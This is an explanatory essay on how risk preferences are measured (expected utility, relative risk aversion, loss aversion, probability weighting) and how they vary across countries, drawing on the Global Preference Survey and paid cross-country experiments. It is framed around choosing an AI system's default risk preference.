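# How risk preferences differ across people and countries, and what that means for an AI system's default

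## What is a risk preference, and how is it expressed as a number?

A risk preference is how much of an average outcome a person will give up to avoid uncertainty, or how much uncertainty they will accept for a better average outcome. Suppose two people each hold a ticket on a fair coin toss. Heads leaves the holder with 150 dollars to live on for the week, and tails leaves them with 50. A buyer offers each person 80 dollars for the ticket. One sells and the other does not, although both understand the terms and prefer more money to less.

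Economists and psychologists have measured differences in risk preference between countries, between women and men, between age groups, and between individuals of the same country, sex and age group. These differences matter to anyone who decides on behalf of many people at once, as an AI system with users all over the world does. When a user asks whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid but less secure one, without stating a view on risk, the system still has to apply some trade-off between risk and average outcome. That trade-off is its default risk preference. To judge how well one default can suit everybody, we first need a way to express risk preferences as numbers.

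### From expected value to expected utility

The expected value of a gamble is its average outcome, calculated by multiplying each possible amount by its probability and adding the products. The ticket has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 150 = 100 dollars, so the person who sells at 80 gives up 20 dollars on average. That sale is a mistake if everyone ought to rank gambles by expected value.

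In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli (1954) rejected the rule of expected value, which takes no account of who holds the ticket. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price, because a thousand ducats mean more to a poor man than to a rich one.

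His solution was to average utility instead of money. Let u(x) be the utility of ending up with the amount x, meaning how much that amount is worth to the person. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. A person who follows expected utility theory picks the option with the highest expected utility. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble, so its utility equals the gamble's expected utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the certainty equivalent is lower than the expected value, and the person is risk-averse. If every dollar adds the same utility, the two are equal and the person is risk-neutral.

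The theory doesn't require the value of an extra dollar to fall at any particular rate. The person who sold the ticket has a certainty equivalent below $80, and the person who kept it has one above $80. Both chose correctly, given what money is worth to them.

Bernoulli supposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what one already owns, which makes u(x) the logarithm of x. On that curve, anyone in his story with less than 40,500 ducats besides the ticket is poor enough that he should sell it for 9,000, and anyone with more than 49,500 is rich enough that he should buy it at that price. Bernoulli applied the same reasoning to a merchant shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St Petersburg, at a season when five ships in a hundred sink and insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is only 500 rubles, but the merchant should still insure if his other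 wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer who owns more than about 14,243 should sell him the policy.

### Relative risk aversion

The logarithm belongs to a family of curves, and a single number, γ, picks out the member:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), with u(x) = ln x at γ = 1.

At γ = 1 the fraction would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it. As γ approaches 1, the curve approaches the logarithm, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Economists call γ relative risk aversion. A person with γ = 0 is risk-neutral, and higher values mean more risk aversion.

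The earlier ticket gives an even chance of ending with 50 or 150. At γ = 2 the formula reduces to u(x) = −1/x, so the two outcomes have utilities of −0.0200 and −0.0067. Their average is −0.0133, which is the utility of a sure 75. Bernoulli worked through the γ = 1 case himself, using two players who each have 100 ducats and stake half on a fair game. He valued each player's position at √(50 × 150), a little under 87 ducats.

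| γ | Certainty equivalent of an even chance of 50 or 150 | Average outcome given up for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 |
| 5 | about 59 | about 41 |

So the person who sold at 80 might have a γ of 2, and the one who kept the ticket might have a γ of 1. The certainty equivalent stays above 50, the ticket's lowest possible payout, no matter how high γ is.

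The measure goes back to the statistician John Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964), which also covers risks measured as a proportion of total assets. Relative risk aversion is −x·u″(x)/u′(x), the curvature of the utility function scaled by the amount at hand. For the family above, this equals γ at every x, so the unit of money doesn't matter. Multiplying both outcomes by ten also multiplies the certainty equivalent by ten. This makes it easier to compare people who earn in different currencies and at very different levels.

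However, the size of the stake relative to wealth also matters. For modest risks, the share of wealth that a person would give up for certainty is roughly γ × s² / 2, where s is the standard deviation of the outcome as a share of wealth. Someone with 100 dollars and a γ of 2 who faces a coin toss to win or lose 10 dollars would give up 1 dollar to avoid it. If the stake were five times as large, at 50 dollars, they would give up 25 times as much, or 25 dollars.

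Published values of γ differ widely, partly because studies define x differently. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found a mean of 0.33 for gains. Nearly all of those estimates come from gambles in which x is the money at stake. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer γ from how consumption changes over time. After correcting for publication bias (some results are more easily published than others), it put the mean at 1 in economics and at 2 to 7 in finance. For the ticket, a γ of 0.33 gives a certainty equivalent of about 96, and a γ of 7 gives about 56. A value of γ is therefore of little use unless the reader knows what the study counted as x.

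The choice of x affects what the model predicts. Someone with a total wealth of 30,000 dollars and a γ of 2 would pay only about 33 cents to avoid a coin toss for 100 dollars. Yet many people refuse such a toss even when the prize is somewhat larger than the possible loss. The economist Matthew Rabin worked out what follows if the curvature of utility over total wealth is the whole explanation. As Stefánsson reports in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, a person who at every level of wealth turns down an even chance of winning 105 dollars or losing 100 would also have to turn down an even chance of losing 2,000 or winning any sum, which hardly anyone would do. This follows because each refusal implies that money just above one's present wealth is worth a little less than money just below it, and over many levels of wealth these reductions multiply until an extra dollar is worth almost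 nothing.

### Loss aversion and probability weighting

Rabin suggested that people who refuse small gambles are loss-averse. They judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and they give losses more weight. The weight is usually written as λ, the number of times as much a loss counts as a gain of the same size. If λ is 2, a person offered an even chance of winning 150 dollars or losing 100 counts the loss as 200 and declines, even though the gamble would bring in 25 dollars on average. Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on the starting point. A ticket that pays either 50 or 150 dollars involves no loss for someone who had nothing before, but someone who already regarded 100 dollars as their own would see it as a loss of 50 or a gain of 50.

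People may also choose as if probabilities were larger or smaller than they are, which economists express by replacing the probability p with a weight w(p). A person who treats a 1 per cent chance as if it were 5 per cent will overpay for lottery tickets, which looks like a taste for risk, and for insurance against rare disasters, which looks like an aversion to it. People typically respond too weakly to differences in probability, and so become more risk-averse as the chance of winning rises. Imai and colleagues are more confident of this pattern than of anything else in their data, and put the probability of seeing it in a new study at about 99 per cent.

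A pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais shows that no value of γ can account for everything people do. In Stefánsson's version, many people prefer a sure 2,400 pounds to a 33-in-34 chance of 2,500. Many also prefer a 33-in-100 chance of 2,500 to a 34-in-100 chance of 2,400. The first choice requires 34 × u(2,400) to exceed 33 × u(2,500) + u(0), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility curve allows both.

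Philosophers disagree about whether these further reasons are mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of at least one. Expected utility theory represents both by the same curve, although only the first drinker values the second cup less. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed that a person may reasonably give extra weight to worse outcomes, in addition to assigning each outcome a utility. Critics reply that people who choose this way may abandon their own plans halfway through or turn down free information.

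Differences in what money is worth to the two ticket holders are enough to make both choices reasonable, so they don't need to settle this dispute. It is harder to avoid for someone who acts on another person's behalf, because a person who has simply overestimated a probability would presumably want the error corrected, while a considered wish to avoid the worst outcome should be followed.

### Risk perception and ambiguity aversion

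Two people with the same risk preference can still choose differently if they differ in risk perception, which is how risky an option seems to them. In *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, Weber and Hsee asked respondents in China, the United States, Germany and Poland what they would pay for risky financial options. Judged by these prices, the Chinese respondents were significantly less risk-averse than the Americans. But most of this difference was associated with how risky the options seemed to them, and attitudes towards perceived risk were similar across the four countries. This is a single study of one kind of decision, but it shows that two countries can differ in their choices without differing in risk preference.

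Economists and psychologists also use the word "risk" differently. Hertwig, Wulff and Mata point out in *Three gaps and what they may mean for risk preference* (2018) that economists usually have in mind the variance of money payoffs, and psychologists the readiness to do things that may end in loss or harm. Mata, Frey and colleagues mention substance use and crime as examples of such behavior. A careful investor who smokes is therefore risk-averse in the economists' sense but a risk-taker in the psychologists' sense.

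Perception may affect choices even when the experimenter states every probability. Imai and colleagues found that how a study asked its questions predicted its estimates better than any other feature of the study, which is a problem if the estimates are supposed to measure a fixed preference. They also cite an experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea, who removed the risk from such tasks but kept them just as complicated, and found the same weak response to probabilities. Some of what looks like probability weighting may therefore be difficulty with the arithmetic.

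Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Suppose a bet pays 20 dollars for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A woman who would pay at most 8 dollars to bet on the first urn is risk-averse, because the bet's expected value is 10 dollars. If she would pay at most 6 dollars to bet on the second, the 2-dollar difference reflects her ambiguity aversion. Her chances are no worse with the second urn if she picks her colour by tossing a coin, because she then wins half the time whatever the mix. Most decisions outside the laboratory also involve unknown probabilities, so a cautious choice about a job or an investment may reflect risk preference, risk perception and ambiguity aversion together.

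### Reading a difference between groups

Surveys score people's willingness to take risks rather than estimating γ, and a higher score means more risk-taking. The points on a survey scale have no natural size, so researchers report differences in standard deviations, as in the Global Preference Survey of 76 countries. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. A difference of d means that two groups' averages are d standard deviations apart.

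A difference of d standard deviations between two groups is easier to grasp as the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other. If both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same standard deviation, the gap between the two people's scores is also bell-shaped. Measured in units of that standard deviation, the gap has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The chance is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell-shaped distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average, so Φ(0) is one half.

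When two groups' averages differ by d standard deviations, a randomly chosen member of the higher group scores above a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 56 per cent of the time at d = 0.2, 64 per cent at d = 0.5 and 76 per cent at d = 1. For comparison, East Carolina University's *CL*, a teaching note on this statistic, gives the average heights of young adults in the United States as 69.7 inches for men and 64.3 for women. That is a difference of about two standard deviations, and a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92 per cent of the time. At d = 0.2, anyone who guessed from group membership alone which of two people, one from each group, was more willing to take risks would be wrong 44 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. About 42 per cent of the lower group score above the higher group's average. Converting a difference of 0.2 standard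 deviations into dollars, or into a difference in γ, requires a study that links survey answers to choices between gambles.

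## What did the Global Preference Survey ask, and how much do countries differ?

The economists who designed the Global Preference Survey chose questions by how well the answers predicted decisions made for real money. The polling company Gallup then put these questions to 80,000 people in 76 countries. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for risk preference and five other traits, including patience and trust.

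Gallup collected the answers in 2012 as part of its World Poll, an annual survey of people aged 15 and over. The 76 countries hold about 90 per cent of the world's population. Twenty-five are in Europe, 22 in Asia and the Pacific, 15 in the Americas and 14 in Africa. Gallup drew a random sample in each country, with a median size of 1,000 people. The samples in China, India and Iran were about two and a half times as large, and those in Haiti and Suriname had 504 people each. Interviewers had seven to eight minutes for all twelve questions, two of which measured risk preference.

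### How the researchers chose the questions

Paying tens of thousands of people according to their choices would have cost too much, so the researchers looked for survey questions that could replace a paid experiment. They ran the experiment once, with 409 German undergraduates, and had the same students answer a long list of candidate questions.

In the paid part, each student worked through two lists of 21 choices between a gamble and a sure payment. The gamble was always an even chance of 1,000 points or nothing, and the sure payment rose from one row to the next. The row in which a student switched to the sure payment measured that student's willingness to take risks. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026), which later repeated the procedure in other countries, reports that 1,000 points were worth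 8 euros. It also explains that the students made the paid choices and answered the survey questions about risk in sessions a week apart, which limited the influence of one set of answers on the other.

The researchers tested roughly 30 candidate questions for each trait, according to the Global Preferences Survey website. They kept the pair of questions whose answers together best predicted the paid choices. For risk, the best pair was an unpaid version of the list of choices and a general self-rating. The full list was too long for a short interview, so the world survey used a sequence of five choices instead.

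### Five choices and a self-rating

The interviewer asked respondents to imagine choosing between a sure payment and a draw with an even chance of winning a fixed prize or nothing. In the German version, which the online appendix to *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* sets out in full, the prize was 300 euros and the first sure payment was 160. Anyone who took the sure payment got a lower offer in the next question, and anyone who took the draw got a higher one. Survey researchers call this a staircase. Each answer narrows the range in which the respondent's certainty equivalent can lie, as in this example:

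| Question | Sure payment offered (euros) | Choice | Certainty equivalent lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | Sure payment | below 160 |
| 2 | 80 | Draw | between 80 and 160 |
| 3 | 120 | Sure payment | between 80 and 120 |
| 4 | 100 | Draw | between 100 and 120 |
| 5 | 110 | Sure payment | between 100 and 110 |

Five choices with two options each can end in 2⁵ = 32 ways, which the researchers numbered from 1 (least willing to take risks) to 32. The respondent in the table ends at 11. A risk-neutral respondent ends at 15 or 16, because the draw has an expected value of 150 euros. Someone with a γ of 0.33, the mean that Imai and colleagues found, would also end at 11, because their certainty equivalent for the draw is 300 × 0.5^(1/0.67), or about 107 euros.

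The method is quick, but a respondent can't recover from an early mistake. Suppose the person in the table misheard the first question and chose the draw. The next sure payments offered would be 240, 200, 180 and 170 euros. A person whose certainty equivalent is 107 euros would accept all four and end at 17, the result for someone who likes risk. Such mistakes are one source of the measurement error discussed below.

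The second question was: "Please tell me, in general, how willing or unwilling you are to take risks." Respondents answered on a scale from 0, completely unwilling, to 10, very willing. Because the question doesn't specify a prize or a probability, the answers can reflect how people behave in traffic or in their careers as well as with money. Falk and colleagues justify its use by citing earlier research in which the same self-rating predicted risky behavior in a representative German sample and paid choices among students in several countries.

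To combine the two answers, the researchers converted each one to standard deviations above or below the world average. They then weighted the staircase result by 0.473 and the self-rating by 0.527. Someone who is one standard deviation above average on the staircase and half a standard deviation below average on the self-rating gets a total of 0.473 − 0.264, or about 0.21. The researchers then rescaled the totals so that the scores of all respondents have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The published score therefore only shows how someone compares with other respondents, and a score of 0 means average willingness to take risks, which is different from risk neutrality.

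Both weights come from the German students, and the questions might not work as well elsewhere. Kosfeld and colleagues repeated the paid experiment and the questions with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. In all five countries, the strength of the link between the staircase and paid choices was statistically compatible with the German result. For the self-rating, this was true only in Colombia. When the researchers repeated the search for the best pair of questions, unpaid choices between a gamble and sure sums ranked first everywhere, but the best second question varied. It was willingness to take risks in traffic in Iran and the United States, and the general self-rating only in Germany.

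Changing the second question made little difference to how well the pair predicted paid choices, and the combined score still tracked those choices outside Germany. The interpretation of the score is less certain. Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that self-ratings and paid choices capture different dimensions of risk preference, and the self-rating makes up slightly more than half of the score. A country could therefore rank high because its people accept gambles readily or because they describe themselves as risk-takers.

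### Adapting the questions to 76 countries

An offer of 160 euros means something different to a Malawian farmer than to a German student. The researchers set the amounts in each country at the same share of median household income as in Germany, and rounded them so that respondents could compare them easily. One translator put each question into the local language, another translated it back, and they repeated this until the versions matched.

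Gallup also tried out the questions at the end of 2011 in 22 countries, with 10 to 15 people in each. Some Muslim participants were uneasy about the word "lottery", so the researchers replaced it with "draw". No interviewer reported complaints about the probabilities. But the test was small and covered regions unevenly. Ten of the 22 countries were former Soviet republics, Kenya was the only one in sub-Saharan Africa, and none was in the Americas.

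Some respondents may not have understood the choices or paid attention to them. A respondent can reach 31 or 32 on the staircase only by preferring the draw to a sure payment as large as the draw's top prize, which nobody who simply wants more money should do. Falk and colleagues mention, while correcting a misprinted amount, that 118 of the 1,000 respondents in Vietnam ended there. That is about 12 per cent, compared with the roughly 6 per cent expected if everyone had answered at random. Some respondents probably chose the draw every time without comparing the amounts, which made them look like extreme risk-takers.

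The researchers could not correct two other mistakes. All the amounts in Iran were ten times too high. For 132 respondents in Uganda who took the survey in Runyankole, only the prize in the draw was ten times too high, which made the draw far more attractive than it should have been. The second mistake is more serious for the people it affected, but they were only 13 per cent of the Ugandan sample and a tiny part of the sub-Saharan African sample.

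### Differences between regions and countries

Average willingness to take risks was highest in sub-Saharan Africa and lowest in Europe. The figures below, from Falk and colleagues, are in standard deviations from the average person in the survey.

| Region | Average willingness to take risks | Number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | +0.34 | 11 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | +0.16 | 9 |
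| United States, Canada and Australia | +0.15 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −0.03 | 13 |
| South and East Asia | −0.10 | 13 |
| Western Europe | −0.11 | 11 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 | 16 |

The ten countries with the highest average willingness to take risks are all in Africa or the Middle East, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. China, Japan and South Korea are all relatively cautious. Individual countries differ more than regions do, and their averages span at least one standard deviation.

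The United States, Canada and Australia scored about the same as North Africa and the Middle East, and Western Europe scored about the same as South and East Asia, so the regions don't divide neatly into rich and poor or into Western and non-Western.

Falk and colleagues compared all 2,850 pairs of countries. In 78 per cent of pairs, the two averages differed at the 1 per cent significance level. If the two populations had the same average, random sampling would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. Chance in who was sampled can therefore explain very little of the pattern.

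Differences in interview method are unlikely to explain much of the regional pattern. Gallup interviewed people in person throughout sub-Saharan Africa but mostly by telephone in Western Europe, and people may describe themselves differently in person than by telephone. But Gallup also interviewed people in person in Eastern Europe, where scores were as low as in Western Europe, and by telephone in the United States, Canada and Australia, where scores were above average.

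### Why most of the variation is within countries

Although most pairs of countries differ, knowing which country a person lives in is of little help in predicting that person's score. Falk and colleagues showed this by splitting up the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The total variance is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance of the country averages + average variance within countries

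The between-country share is the first part divided by the total. For willingness to take risks it is 9.0 per cent, and the other 91 per cent is variation among people in the same country. The between-country shares for the survey's five other traits are similar, ranging from 7 to 13.5 per cent.

The total variance of the scores is 1, so the country averages have a standard deviation of √0.09 = 0.30, and scores within a typical country have a standard deviation of √0.91, or about 0.95. Guessing the world average for every respondent would give a typical error of 1. Guessing each respondent's country average instead would reduce this only to about 0.95.

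Given these numbers, we should expect many pairs of countries to differ significantly. With 1,000 respondents in each of two countries, the gap between their averages has a standard error of about 0.95 × √(2/1,000), or 0.043. A gap is significant at the 1 per cent level if it exceeds 2.58 standard errors, or about 0.11 standard deviations. If the country averages follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.30, about 80 per cent of all pairs should be at least that far apart. The actual figure is 78 per cent, close to what we would expect if 9 per cent of the variation is between countries.

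But with a gap of 0.11 standard deviations, a random person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a random person from the other only 53 per cent of the time. With samples this large, a significance test detects differences between averages that hardly matter for predicting what one person will choose.

The gap between sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe is much larger, at 0.34 + 0.11 = 0.45 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.95 within each region, the formula from the previous section gives Φ(0.45 / (0.95 × √2)), or about 0.63. So a random person from sub-Saharan Africa would report more willingness to take risks than a random Western European about 63 per cent of the time. Nearly a third of Western Europeans score above the sub-Saharan average.

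Adding a few more facts about a person improves the prediction only modestly. Sex, age and self-rated ability in mathematics are all related to willingness to take risks, and together with country they account for about 17 per cent of the variance. Replacing countries with regions within them, such as states or provinces, raises the figure to 22 per cent. More than three quarters of the variance is therefore among people in the same region, even after allowing for those three characteristics.

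### Correcting for measurement error

Some of this remaining variation is measurement error. A respondent who mishears a question or answers carelessly gets a score that is too high or too low. These errors largely cancel out in an average of 1,000 people, so they add almost nothing to the variance between countries. But they do add to the variance within countries, which makes the between-country share of the variance look smaller than it is.

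In the online appendix, Falk and colleagues treat each score as the sum of a true preference and a random error. If q is the part of the total variance that comes from error, the corrected between-country share is

corrected share = measured share / (1 − q).

Researchers can estimate q by measuring the same people twice. If true preferences stay the same and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the test–retest correlation equals 1 − q. Falk and colleagues cite correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 for single questions like theirs. Dividing 9.0 per cent by 0.6 gives 15 per cent, and by 0.5 gives 18 per cent. They also consider a correlation of 0.33 as a very cautious case.

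The same correction makes the regions more distinct, because removing the error reduces the variation within each one. The last column below repeats the earlier comparison using true preferences instead of measured scores.

| Test–retest correlation | Between-country share | Chance that a random person from sub-Saharan Africa is more willing to take risks than a random Western European |
|---|---|---|
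| 1 (no error) | 9% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 69% |
| 0.33 | 27% | 74% |

The test–retest correlation would have to be as low as 0.18 for half of the variation to be between countries. All the evidence that Falk and colleagues cite indicates a much higher correlation, so their conclusion that most of the variation is within countries is secure, although the exact share is uncertain.

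The range of 15 to 18 per cent may even be a little high, because it relies on correlations for single questions, and a score that combines two questions is usually more reliable than either one. The correction also assumes that errors are independent from person to person. But if a translated phrase sounds more reckless in one language than in another, it shifts the answers of everyone surveyed in that language in the same direction. Averaging doesn't remove that error, and it looks exactly like a real difference between countries.

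### How comparable are the country averages?

The self-rating is the part of the score most exposed to such shared errors. "Very willing to take risks" has no fixed meaning, and people may judge themselves against those around them. If they do, a cautious person in a very cautious country may report average willingness, and the survey will understate the difference between countries. Falk and colleagues use self-rated mathematical ability only for comparisons within countries, because people in different countries may interpret the question differently. The same objection seems to apply to self-rated willingness to take risks.

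The survey's country averages correlate in the expected direction, but weakly, with two other measures. The World Values Survey asks people how much they resemble someone for whom adventure and taking risks are important. Across the 47 countries with data from both surveys, the correlation between the rankings is 0.32. For the uncertainty avoidance index of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, where a high value is supposed to mean more caution, the correlation is −0.38 across 62 countries. These weak correlations don't necessarily count against the Global Preference Survey, since Hofstede's index is based mainly on employees of one company, IBM, and includes questions about nervousness and health. But the order of countries differs noticeably depending on which source is used.

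Some samples also leave out large groups. In the United Arab Emirates, Gallup interviewed only Emiratis and Arab expatriates, who make up less than half of the adult population. The same restriction excluded about a fifth of adults in Saudi Arabia. Both countries belong to a region that scored above average, but their published averages cover only part of their populations.

The answers are now fourteen years old, and the survey's website describes only the 2012 data. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available international data. Its team overlaps heavily with the one that designed the original survey. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of the paper on a research blog, the team merged the Global Preference Survey with the World Values Survey and other sources, extending coverage to 116 countries.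 They found that country rankings are very stable across representative samples, and they take this as evidence that the differences are not just a product of survey design.

That reading is more optimistic than the correlation of 0.32 suggests. The new dataset can show whether preferences in the original 76 countries have changed since 2012 only if its other sources surveyed those countries again with comparable questions. Merging surveys also doesn't change the fact that the choices were hypothetical, so people who told an interviewer they would take the draw over 160 euros did not stand to lose the money.

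## Do experiments with real money show the same differences between countries?

Experiments with real payments show most of the same regional pattern as the Global Preference Survey, but the results differ for the United States. Americans scored above average in willingness to take risks in the survey, while American students were among the most cautious when their choices earned them money.

The fullest evidence comes from *All over the map*, a 2019 paper by the economists Olivier l'Haridon and Ferdinand Vieider. It compared 2,939 students in 30 countries, who made their choices between September 2011 and October 2012, about the same time as the Gallup interviews.

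### How the experiment worked

Each student worked through 28 gambles on paper. Fourteen involved only gains, 13 involved only losses, and one combined a possible gain with a possible loss. A typical gamble paid 20 euros or nothing, and the chance of winning rose in steps of one eighth.

For each gamble, the student filled in a choice list like those in the German experiment behind the Global Preference Survey, with sure amounts ranging from the gamble's worst outcome to its best. The researchers estimated the certainty equivalent as the midpoint between the two sure amounts where the student switched between the gamble and the sure amount. At the end, they picked one choice at random and paid the student based on it. A student who always took the option with the higher expected value could expect about €18, including €4 for turning up.

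The researchers adjusted all amounts for purchasing power, so that €20 became 120 birr in Ethiopia and 80 yuan in China. These conversions are never exact, but in a pilot study, raising or lowering the stakes by 20 per cent did not change the estimates.

Losses are harder to study because few students would sign up for an experiment that might cost them money. The researchers therefore gave students an initial sum equal to the largest possible loss and deducted any losses from it. Because students weren't risking their own money, the experiment may understate how strongly people react to losing their savings.

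### A formula for probability weighting

L'Haridon and Vieider's main model treats every euro as equally valuable, which is reasonable for stakes this small. Risk preference then depends only on loss aversion and on the weight w(p) that a person gives to a probability p. For a chance p of winning €20, the certainty equivalent is simply 20 × w(p). The weight follows a formula by the behavioral scientist Drazen Prelec:

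w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

If α and β are both 1, w(p) equals p and the person is risk-neutral. The parameter α measures sensitivity to probability. When it is below 1, the person responds too weakly to differences between middling probabilities, a pattern economists call likelihood-insensitivity. The parameter β shifts the whole curve. For gains, a higher β lowers the weights and so makes the person less willing to take risks, which is why the researchers call β pessimism.

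Take a person with α = 0.65 and β = 1 who has an even chance of winning €20. Here −ln 0.5 is 0.693, which becomes 0.788 when raised to the power 0.65. The weight is exp(−0.788), or 0.455, and the certainty equivalent is about €9.10. The last column of the table shows the relative risk aversion that a researcher would infer from each gamble alone.

| Chance of winning €20 | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Implied γ |
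|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | €2.50 | €4.00 | −0.3 |
| 1/2 | €10.00 | €9.10 | 0.1 |
| 7/8 | €17.50 | €15.30 | 0.5 |

A negative γ means the person would pay more for the gamble than it returns on average. The same person seeks risk when the chance is small and avoids it when the chance is large. With β = 1, the switch comes at 1/e, or about 37 per cent, whatever α is. Lowering β to 0.8 raises the certainty equivalent of the even-chance gamble to about €10.65 and moves the switch to about 59 per cent.

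This model fitted the students' choices much better than expected utility theory did. In the supplement to *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider also let the value of an extra euro change with the amount. The main differences between countries survived, but the order of some countries changed, so small gaps in β between two countries mean little.

### What held in every country

When they could only gain, students in every country responded too weakly to probability. The average α for gains was below 0.9 in all 30 countries, and the estimate for the whole sample was 0.60. The overall estimate for losses was similar, at 0.64, but students in Guatemala weighted losses at close to their actual probabilities. Students in every country were loss averse on average, with an overall λ of 1.94.

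Students varied widely around these averages. The model implies that about 82 per cent had an α below 1 for gains, and only 12 per cent were close to treating probabilities at face value. λ was between 1 and 5 for 94 per cent of students.

The two patterns are the core of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the questions from the 1979 study. The original results replicated for 94 per cent of the questions, although some effects were weaker. Those choices were hypothetical, so the general patterns don't seem to depend on whether researchers pay for the answers.

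### Where students accepted more risk

Students in poorer countries were more willing to take risks, whether they could only gain or only lose. The next table shows the country estimates from l'Haridon and Vieider's supplement, converted into euros. The figures are for male students, because the estimates treat sex separately. The last column gives the largest loss a student would risk for an even chance of winning €20.

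| Country | 1/8 chance of €20 | 1/2 chance of €20 | 7/8 chance of €20 | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €3.2 | €8.9 | €15.8 | €12.1 |
| United States | €3.1 | €9.1 | €16.1 | €11.3 |
| China | €3.9 | €9.6 | €16.0 | €11.1 |
| Vietnam | €5.2 | €10.4 | €16.1 | €12.0 |
| United Kingdom | €4.3 | €11.0 | €17.3 | €8.9 |
| Ethiopia | €6.2 | €11.1 | €16.2 | €10.2 |
| Nicaragua | €6.9 | €11.5 | €16.2 | €9.2 |
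| Nigeria | €8.6 | €10.7 | €13.4 | €9.0 |

An American student would exchange a 50 per cent chance of winning €20 for a sure €9.10, while an Ethiopian student would want €11.10. Under the formula, the American seeks risk until the chance of winning reaches about 29 per cent, and the Ethiopian until it reaches about 64 per cent. The relationship with national income has exceptions. British students accepted about as much risk as Ethiopian students when the odds were even, and Indian students were nearly as pessimistic as students in rich countries.

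The gap depends on the odds. At a one-in-eight chance, the Ethiopian student values the gamble twice as highly as the American does, but at seven in eight they value it almost equally. A survey limited to even chances, such as the Global Preference Survey, can't detect this change.

The pattern for pure losses is similar but less regular. By the same calculation, the American student would pay about €10.10 to avoid an even chance of losing €20, and the Ethiopian student about €8.80.

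The last column of the table shows a different pattern because students in poorer countries were also more loss-averse. The estimated λ is about 1.6 for the American student and 2.5 for the Ethiopian. When a gamble could end in either a gain or a loss, this greater loss aversion cancelled out their greater tolerance of risk. The Ethiopian, Nicaraguan and Nigerian students would risk slightly less than the American for the same prize. The experiment included only one such gamble, so the exact amounts are uncertain. But many important decisions, such as leaving a job or starting a business, can also end in a gain or a loss, and the finding that people in poorer countries accept more risk may not hold for those decisions.

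Careless or confused answers could also produce part of the pattern. The model's random error for a €20 gamble has a standard deviation of about €3 for American students and €7 for Nigerians. People who switch at a random row of the choice list have an average certainty equivalent of €10, whatever the chance of winning. That looks like risk-seeking at low probabilities and caution at high ones, and it may explain much of the Nigerian results. It can't explain the Ethiopian and Nicaraguan results at even odds, because random switching would not push the average above €10.

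### How much of the variation lies between countries?

In the model, β for gains is the closest equivalent to the survey's willingness to take risks. Country accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation between individuals in β for gains, 6.4 per cent in β for losses, and around 30 per cent in α and λ. Countries therefore differ more in how strongly people respond to probabilities and losses than in people's general willingness to gamble.

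In the Global Preference Survey, differences between countries accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in risk preferences, or about 15 to 18 per cent after correction for measurement error. The corrected range is the better comparison with l'Haridon and Vieider's result, because they estimate random error separately. The two studies used different questions and different kinds of people, and both found that most of the variation is within countries.

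Adding students' individual characteristics to the country labels barely increased the share of variation that the model explained. National statistics were more useful for explaining differences between countries. Income per head, inequality, membership of the oil cartel OPEC and the use of a private university together accounted for roughly 40 to 70 per cent of the variation that the country labels explained, depending on the parameter.

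### What student samples can distort

Students are easy to recruit and similar in age and education, which makes countries easier to compare. But this similarity probably also makes the share of variation that is between countries too large, because samples with few older or less educated people miss some of the variation within each country. The samples were also small, averaging 98 students per country, with 61 in Australia and 204 in China, compared with about 1,000 people in a typical country in the Gallup survey.

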